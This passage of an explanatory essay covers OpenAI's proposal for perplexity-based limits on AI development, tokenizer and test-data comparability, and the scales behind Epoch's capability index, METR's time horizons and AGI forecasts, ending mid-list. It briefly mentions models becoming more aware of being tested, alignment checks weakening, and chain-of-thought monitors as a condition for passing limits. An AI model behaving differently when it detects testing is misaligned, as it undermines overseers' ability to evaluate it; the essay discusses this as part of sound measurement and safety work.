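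Both companies chose measures that models soon outgrew or that the company soon replaced. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, a measure he expects to last longer, in the OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should use it to compare models and should agree on common limits based on it and other measurements.

To calculate a model's log-perplexity, developers split a piece of unseen writing or code into *N* tokens and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token before seeing it. They then average the negative logarithms:

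log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in a text. Suppose the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Since *e* to the power of 1.39 is about 4, the model was on average as uncertain as someone guessing between four equally likely tokens.

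The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, writes perplexity as a power of 2, which is correct when the logarithms are base 2. The table uses *e* because Pachocki treats the measure as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which machine-learning software normally computes with natural logarithms. With base 2, the values of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76 would give perplexities of 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69.

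| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

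When log-perplexity falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) rises only from 37% to 47%. Pachocki argues that these small gains accompany large changes in what models can do. To predict the next line of a proof or a program, a model has to learn something about mathematics or programming. Among open models, average scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks have risen almost in a straight line as prediction improved. Their correlations with bits per character, a measure closely related to log-perplexity for which lower is also better, are about −0.94 and −0.95.

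OpenAI measures perplexity on the base model, before the training that turns it into a product. Pachocki thinks of the base model as having latent capabilities, which developers bring out with prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He also thinks perplexity will outlast task benchmarks. Testing GPT-2 on most of today's benchmarks would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the ones researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

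A limit on perplexity would also apply to dangers that nobody has listed. This partly answers Collman and colleagues, who complain that frameworks guard only against the risks their writers could foresee. Pachocki says he doesn't know what capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects that by then the main methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will be more aware of being tested.

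Pachocki's more immediate worry is that AI will speed up research on pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at about 0.76 began solving them in large numbers. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Better models would then help build even better ones, possibly faster than researchers learn to monitor them.

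He wants the industry to agree on a first limit and on what developers must achieve before exceeding it. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's intermediate reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He doesn't name a limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

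In a separate statement, OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. The company wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. It accepts that interpreting shared standards will require some judgement. The limit could therefore be a number, but developers and regulators would still have to agree on what counts as adequate monitoring.

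### Comparing one laboratory with another

Perplexity is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of code equally well, so that the negative log-probabilities add up to 200 for each. The first model's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, produces 250 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 200/250 = 0.80. The second model's tokenizer produces 200 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 200/200 = 1.00. If developers had to stop once log-perplexity fell below 0.90, the first would have to stop and the second could continue, although their models are equally good. Lambert warns that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary, the set of tokens that a model uses.

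Bits per byte solves this part of the problem. It divides the total by the length of the original text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × tokens) / (bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example score 0.29. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* lists this correction among several established ones, including bits per character, which divides by the number of characters.

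The choice of test data is harder to correct for. OpenAI tests models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained on similar code has an advantage on this test. Pachocki excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the series because, given their training data, their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

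Microsoft has shown that models from different companies can be compared directly. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, or a perplexity of 2.27. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, put the model in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He explained that the two companies use the same tokenizer, as quoted in thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

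Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other developers might need bits per byte and different test sets. Anthropic or Google would have to run its models on code written by a competitor, or OpenAI would have to run its models on something new. Microsoft's figure also covers only the base model, so it can't be used to compare Microsoft's finished products with OpenAI's.

A wider mix of texts could make the choice of data matter less. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) measured models on three mixes of three datasets each: web text, code and miscellaneous material. All the text was newer than the models' training data. Scores on the three mixes correlated strongly, but scores on individual datasets correlated less consistently. One company's codebase may therefore be a less stable measure than a mix that several companies choose together.

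### Progress that perplexity doesn't register

Mowshowitz points out that log-perplexity in OpenAI's data hardly differed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Only GPT-4.5, a larger model, stood out in between. The steep improvement began with GPT-5.3 in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term research and spending on computing, and a smaller part to automation.

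Models improved greatly in the meantime. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few months before GPT-5.2, so nearly all of this 24-point rise falls within the flat part of the perplexity series. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's log-perplexity, they could still have made most of this progress.

Most of the gain came from teaching models to reason through problems and from other training after the base model was complete. Pachocki can fairly reply that GPT-4's base model made this possible, since it was the first that could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively. But that makes it harder to choose a limit, because developers would need to estimate how much capability they could still draw out of a base model at 0.75, for instance, before deciding that 0.75 was safe.

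The flat stretch could be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the same total loss would give a log-perplexity of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, which would hide some real improvement. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, argues that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code may exaggerate how much they have improved in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact but considers it possible.

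Ivanov tried to measure how much AI improves without better perplexity. He used 19 open-weight (freely downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation that predicts each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, corrected for the tokenizer. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI.

For models with the same perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the pace remained when perplexity stayed fixed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on other text, which suggests that Ord's concern makes little difference, at least for these models.

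If the same holds for the leading closed models, a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Over three years, ECI would rise by about 21 points instead of 40. The limit could slow progress by less than that, because developers who couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into later training. There is some sign of this in OpenAI's history, where ECI rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, faster than Ivanov's 6.9, although that period included the arrival of reasoning models and may not be typical.

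Ivanov doesn't think this makes the limit a bad idea, since halving the rate might be worthwhile and could even be the right amount. He also warns that developers might find ways to make their models' perplexity look worse than it should. As an extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it was.

### How researchers and rivals have replied

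Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, it misses advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some log-perplexity left. If that floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the remaining distance, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the floor is 0.30, the same step reduces the distance by only about a sixth, from 0.46 to 0.38. Pachocki expects ever smaller gains to bring ever larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. A limit set 0.02 too low might then allow far more capability than intended.

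Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between 0.72 and 0.70, who can't tell from past values which of the two comes before a particular danger. Mowshowitz adds that perplexity fell while much else about AI was improving, so the drop may not have caused the leap in mathematics. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model could, for instance, become very good at predicting a popular mistake.

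Two people at METR welcomed the publication. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was less sure it was exactly right for setting the pace. But he thought it much better than relying on computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Perplexity reflects those gains if they produce a better base model.

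Mowshowitz supports perplexity as one measure among several. He suggests that companies start by publishing the trend within their own model families, even if outsiders can't yet compare companies. A steep fall in perplexity from one model to the next would be worth knowing about with any tokenizer, as long as the company used the same one for every model.

At the end of November 2026, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. Microsoft was the only other developer he reported as having done so. Anthropic had said it prefers capability evaluations, which test directly for abilities such as hacking, whereas perplexity is further removed from real tasks. But he complained that Anthropic had not named a specific alternative metric, so other companies could not tell what limit they would be agreeing to.

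He also thought that American securities law might prevent Anthropic from releasing a figure for now. The company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. A new number could lead investors to ask why it was missing from the sale documents. Outsiders will be able to compare any figure Anthropic publishes after that date with Microsoft's 0.819 only if the company uses OpenAI's test set and either uses the same tokenizer or reports the figure in bits per byte.

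## Whether capability scores show how much better a system is, or only which is better

It is easy to see which of two models scored higher on the same test, but forecasters and regulators usually also want to know whether a new model is a big leap, whether progress is speeding up, and how far AI still is from a given level. The answers depend on the size of the gaps between scores, and researchers disagree about whether the gaps on any current measure of AI accurately reflect differences in capability.

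Epoch AI describes the scale of its Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale in Stevens's terms. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the data support little more than an ordinal scale: ECI and its rivals can put models in roughly the right order but can't show how far apart they are.

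Numerical cut-offs only require scores to rank systems in the right order, so they work even if scores don't show how much better one system is than another. But if only the order is reliable, we can't conclude from the scores that a model with an ECI of 153 is close to a level that begins at 155, or that models approached that level twice as fast this year as last year.

### How Epoch builds its index

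School examiners had a version of this problem long before AI. *Scaling I* (2025) warns against assuming that 20 correct answers on one version of a test mean the same as 20 on another, because the number of correct answers depends on which questions are in the test. AI benchmarks differ far more than two versions of a school test. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, one version of GPT-5 mini gets 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

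Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to put such results on one scale. They give each model a single number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive to differences between models, but only within a narrow range. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the benchmark covers a wider range, with fewer questions and noisier results at each point.

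Nobody can observe *C*, *D* or *α* directly. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and computed the values that best reproduced those scores. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method depends on different models having scores on the same benchmarks. If models X and Y both have scores on one benchmark, and Y and Z both have scores on another, the method can be used to compare X with Z even if they have no benchmark in common.

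The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty gives exactly the same predicted scores, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. In the paper, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on a scale whose zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This rescaling is as harmless as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the zero is still arbitrary, so GPT-5 isn't "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

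### The choice of curve

The shape of the curve has more influence because it determines how large each step is. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve places a model that scores 27% one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% at that difficulty, and a model that scores 88% two units above it. The gap between the two stronger models is therefore twice the gap between the two weaker ones, but only 1.65 times as large in percentage points (38 against 23).

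Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The table shows the size of three improvements under each curve, with the rise from 27% to 50% as one unit.

| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.43 |

Going from 88% to 98% is almost as big an advance as going from 50% to 88% on the logistic curve, but about a quarter as big on the straight line. The data don't show which is right. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%, and they were about equally good at predicting scores the researchers had held back.

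Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for ECI as a whole, because most reasonable curves would put the models in a similar order and show a similar overall rise. He is more worried that the method uses the same curve for every benchmark, only shifted and stretched. A rise from 27% to 50% then has to represent the same gain as a rise from 50% to 73%, whether the benchmark tests chess puzzles, coding or general knowledge. If researchers give each benchmark its own curve, they can still rank the models, but the scores no longer determine the gaps between them.

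Researchers have had the same trouble comparing children across school years, which requires linking tests of different difficulty. *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* compares an older method, by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, with the modern approach that resembles Epoch's. Thurstone's scale is internally consistent, but its units differ from those of the modern scale. Lewis adds that children can appear to learn faster or slower as they get older depending on the method, and that there is little evidence to show which is true.

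In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob 2026), a reader suggested treating benchmarks as contests between models and rating the models as chess federations rate players. In chess's Elo system, a 100-point lead means about a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or masters. Lewis agrees that such ratings have a real unit, but the unit is success in the contest. The best chess programs now never lose to people, partly because they never blunder, but few people would conclude they are infinitely better at chess. A rating based on benchmarks would likewise show how reliably one model outscores another on benchmark questions, which may be a poor guide to how much more it can do elsewhere.

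### How METR gets from success rates to hours

Time horizons look more promising because they are measured in hours, a unit everyone understands. METR pays programmers to complete a set of tasks and records how long each one takes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the easiest tasks, such as recalling a point of programming syntax, take a few seconds. Rewriting a tool for testing financial trades so that it runs faster on graphics chips takes about eight hours, and the hardest tasks take about 30 hours.

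METR then gives the tasks to a model and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(*α*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The equation has the same form as Epoch's, except that METR measures a task's difficulty by *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the model has an even chance of success. For 80% success, the part in brackets must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is therefore *h* × *e*^(−1.39/*α*), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

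A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, by an amount that depends on the slope. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. A second model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 2 has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The first model is ahead at 50% but behind at 80%, so even their ranking can depend on how much reliability a user needs.

The size of an improvement in time horizon depends on whether one counts hours or doublings. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. METR's January 2026 table put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger in hours than the increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 (about 6.7 against 5.3), but much smaller in doublings (about 1.2 against 6.5).

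| | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| In hours and minutes | 5 h 16 min | 6 h 39 min |
| In doublings | 6.5 | 1.2 |

This update was a greater advance in hours than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was about 15% of the 7.7 doublings since GPT-4. The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 predates METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Lewis gives 293 minutes, which makes the step slightly larger, at 1.3 doublings.

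Lewis finds it absurd to treat one version update as a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A doctoral student in mathematics might take minutes to answer an exam question that would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, but that wouldn't make the student thousands of times better at mathematics. On this view, each doubling of the time horizon is a roughly equal step in ability, and the steep curve in hours mostly reflects how human working time grows with difficulty.

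Counting doublings has another advantage, because a horizon in hours depends on which programmers METR hires to do the tasks. METR's own engineers completed some tasks from the organisation's code about ten times faster than outside programmers did. If a new group of programmers did every task in half the time, all the horizons would halve and a cut-off of "eight hours" would become much harder to reach, but the number of doublings between any two models would stay the same.

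Vaintrob is less concerned about time horizons than about most benchmarks because time horizons estimate a quantity that exists outside the test. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do eight-hour jobs might be worth about twice as much as one limited to four-hour jobs. Lewis replies that the benefit to users hasn't closely tracked time horizons. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while the effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Hours are a reasonable unit for planning which jobs to hand over to AI, but these results give little reason to treat them as units of general capability.

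ECI and time horizons also show much the same trend on different scales, although ECI rises in roughly a straight line and horizons in hours curve steeply upwards. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched ECI, it estimated that five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in ECI corresponds to repeated doublings in hours.

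### Too few long tasks

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. That range covers about 3.7 doublings, three times the estimated gain over Opus 4.5. The lower end, 300 minutes, is slightly below the 320 minutes METR had given Opus 4.5.

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence about its upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but that it's hard to say by how much. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

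Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on weeks of such work, since some would have to leave their jobs. Longer jobs are also less like METR's tasks, which need a clear result that it can check. In most workplaces, people's goals change, they depend on colleagues, and they may disagree about whether the result is any good.

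The choice of curve also affects the score. Lewis reports that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by about 25% if all its failures on short tasks are changed to successes. The score falls despite the better results because the curve has only one slope for tasks of all lengths. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis takes this as a sign that METR's short and long tasks behave like two different benchmarks.

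### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The disagreement matters for the claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of improvement on their scale nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's researchers saw a similar change, with horizons doubling about every four months instead of every seven. The two indices are built in very different ways, so each seems to confirm the other.

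Lewis argues that capability scores may share an error. People design benchmarks to distinguish the models that exist or will exist soon, so the tests change along with the models. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning, the skills those models are best at. If testers start measuring the skills that are improving fastest, scores will rise faster even if general capability doesn't improve any faster.

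He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. METR's tasks similarly fall into two groups. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions in software work, and most of the rest are longer tasks made up of many actions. Models' progress speeds up at about the point where they move from the first group to the second.

Longer tasks could make progress appear to speed up even if the underlying skill is not improving any faster. If a task takes 50 actions and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task 36.4% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364). At 99% per action, it succeeds 60.5% of the time. The score on single-action tasks would rise by one percentage point, while the score on the long tasks would rise by about 24.

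Ho and colleagues repeated their fit on 100 random selections of benchmarks and got a median improvement of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 in their main analysis. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI companies report results than on those for which they don't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the overall rate of progress doesn't depend on a handful of tests or on companies training for the ones they advertise. But if most benchmarks since 2024 lean towards reasoning, random selections will too.

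They are also cautious about the acceleration itself. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

According to Lewis, Epoch also looked for the 2024 change in three other measures and found it in METR's horizons and a group of mathematics benchmarks, but not in a benchmark called WeirdML. He thinks this fits his explanation, since WeirdML is a single test with a gentler slope, but he calls his analysis far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case Epoch's fit would correct for the steeper slopes and the acceleration would be real. Refitting ECI separately on older and newer benchmarks could check this, but Lewis didn't try it because so few scores would remain that a genuine change might disappear too. For now, the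 agreement between ECI and METR is weaker evidence of an acceleration than agreement between two unrelated measurements would be.

People's impressions don't always support Epoch's claim about equal "impressiveness". On an early version of the scale, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that people had got used to progress through the many models released in between, or that scores for the earliest models were too sparse. Either could be true, but if people's impressions are discounted when they disagree with the scale, their agreement is only weak evidence for it.

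### What order alone can support

Capability scores can still support some conclusions even if the gaps between them are unreliable. Vaintrob thinks ordinary benchmarks can loosely rank models and show when a model can first do something. She would give up claims such as "we're more than halfway to superhuman coding skills", along with most talk of slowdowns and leaps. Conclusions about direction can also stay the same when the scale changes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, used ECI to measure how far the models in those papers fell short. Two of its main results kept the same direction when Artificial Analysis's index replaced ECI, though that index covered only 55% of the papers.

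Sometimes it is unclear even which system is better. Vaintrob describes two Gemini models tested on FrontierMath. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, and the other solved 60% and 5%. Which is better at mathematics depends on what someone needs it for, and a single score hides the choice of how much weight to give each kind of problem.

A trend in ECI scores can be useful to a forecaster who doesn't know how much capability a point represents. If the score has risen steadily for years, it may keep doing so, and the forecaster can estimate when it will pass 155. But that estimate doesn't show that 155 is the right place to set the level, or that a model ten points below it is a safe distance away.

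People can compare some gaps, and Lewis doesn't claim otherwise. Most would agree that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, even though nobody has a good unit of democracy. Similarly, a developer can often tell a minor update from a major advance by looking at what the models do. Small gaps, or gaps between models with different strengths, are much harder to compare.

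### Steps between levels described in words

Qualitative levels, too, can show which system is better without showing how much better. In Levels of AGI, the Competent, Expert and Virtuoso levels begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Whether the step from Competent to Expert is larger than the step from Expert to Virtuoso depends on how one measures them.

| Measure | Competent to Expert | Expert to Virtuoso |
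|---|---|---|
| Percentile points | 40 | 9 |
| Standard deviations, if skill follows a bell curve | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Rarity of people at that level | 5 times rarer | 10 times rarer |

The first step is more than four times as large as the second when measured in percentile points, but half as large when measured by rarity. The two steps are nearly equal when measured on a bell curve, but only because someone assumed that skill follows a bell curve, just as Epoch assumed a logistic curve.

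Whether level numbers show how much better a system is, or only which is better, matters if someone does arithmetic with them, such as claiming that a system at level 3 is three-fifths of the way to level 5, or that AI has climbed two levels in four years and so will climb the next in two. It matters very little for a rule that depends only on whether a system has reached a given level, such as a hospital's requirement that a doctor check the work of any system below Expert.

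Even equal steps in capability could have very unequal effects. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, which is of little use until it has eliminated almost all of its errors, so nearly all of its usefulness comes from the last fraction of a percent of reliability. With scientific breakthroughs, a system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts might already change the world, and later improvements would add less. A regulator would have to study the consequences in each case to set the threshold, which would need to be near the top of the scale for the autopilot and near the bottom for the scientific system.

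## Which kind of level can be forecast

People can learn from a forecast only if they can later find out whether it was right. Decision analysts check a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but won't guess what vague words mean. If she could answer without asking for clarification, the question has good resolution criteria. She could say whether any model will score above 60% on a named set of 200 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, by the end of 2027. To say whether AI will "hack like an expert" by then, she would need to know which experts are meant and whether a break-in on the fortieth attempt counts.

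A question that a forecaster can answer easily may not be very useful. If she tells a hospital that a model will pass 60% on a set of 200 tasks in March 2027, the hospital knows when those tasks will become easier for AI, but not when to expect intruders, which is the event it cares about. However, if nobody can agree whether that event has happened, forecasters never learn who was right.

A few described events avoid this problem because an institution already judges them. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each of seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians have accepted ways of checking a proof. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of these problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. It will be possible to tell which group was closer, at least if it is clear how much of the proof was the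 AI's own work.

### Two descriptions, 69 years apart

For most forecasts of human-level AI, no one is appointed to decide whether they came true. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. One of its questions is about "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to outperform people at every task. This is stricter than the definition in some other surveys, which covers only most professions. Another question is about "full automation of labor", the point at which all occupations become fully automatable.

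The table gives the 2023 survey results from 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The last column gives the corresponding dates from the 2022 survey.

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

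The date for a 50% chance of full automation is 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job. The survey asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them, which undercuts Sarma and colleagues' explanation that full automation also requires economic deployment. Respondents may have pictured exam questions and computer code when asked about "every task", and nurses and judges when asked about "all occupations".

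AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) calls the two events "conceptually similar" and acknowledges that leaving the full-automation answers out of its headline figure biases the result. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the researchers' date for human-level AI is quoting only the earlier of their answers to two similar questions.

The survey dates have also moved unevenly. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about the same in the 2022 survey, but it moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Nobody can say whether the researchers reacted too slowly before 2022 or overreacted afterwards, because the event hasn't happened and the survey question doesn't specify how to determine whether it has.

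In September 2026, AI Impacts published the results of its next survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and summed them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers had answered in 2024, so their forecasts were about two years old when published. Readers can already compare the near-term forecasts with what happened, which makes the survey more useful as a test of forecasters, though less useful as a guide to current opinion.

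### A panel that decides

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) deals with the lack of an agreed judge by choosing one in advance. Members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer questions about AI at regular intervals. For the panel's question on AGI, AGI counts as having arrived when most panelists say it has, so the clairvoyant could answer the question by counting their votes.

A forecaster then has to predict both what AI will be able to do and how the panelists will interpret it. Suppose 45% of the panelists say in 2035 that AGI exists, and 55% say so in 2036. The question resolves to 2036, even if AI hardly changed that year and a few sceptics left the panel. Everyone can still check the result, but it is a fact about expert opinion.

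Forecasts of this kind are also easy to misread. FRI asked its panel which of several scenarios would best match the state of AI in 2030. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI would, among other things, outperform any human software engineer. After criticism, FRI changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* that quotes the correction.

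The two statements can differ a great deal. An expert who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario puts the chance of a majority choosing it at 0%. Another expert might see a 25% chance that 92% of the panel will choose it and a 75% chance that nobody will. The expected share is still 23%, but the chance of a majority is 25%. With an expected share of 23%, the chance that at least half the panel chooses the rapid scenario can be anywhere from 0% to 46%. The upper limit is 46% because 0.46 × 50% = 23%.

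### Forecasts that AI overtook

Numerical forecasts let forecasters find out sooner that they were wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. AI therefore reached the experts' 2030 figure about five years early.

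The benchmark's problems change over time, and later models could score lower on a harder set, but the question will still resolve to at least 33%. The experts can therefore already see that they were too cautious, and by how much.

An earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt had similar results. Sarma and colleagues report that he collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were far above what most forecasters had thought likely. Forecasts by the Metaculus community and by Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities came closest to how often things happened. Professional superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too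 low.

This is an advantage of numerical levels. If the same people had forecast "expert-level mathematics" instead, they might still have been arguing two years later about whether a model had reached it. But the experiment doesn't show that people who predict benchmark scores well can also predict when AI will replace a team of programmers.

Numerical questions can also become ambiguous when the measuring instrument changes. FRI has asked its panel about the 80% time horizon that METR will report for the end of 2026. METR has revised its tasks and its method since it introduced the measure, so the question has to specify which version counts and how to resolve it if the best models exceed the range METR can measure reliably.

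### Why Metaculus's date moved later

One of the best-known numerical questions about AGI is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), on the forecasting platform Metaculus. An older wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

- reliably passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which a system has to pass for human in conversation
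- scoring at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret
- reaching the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
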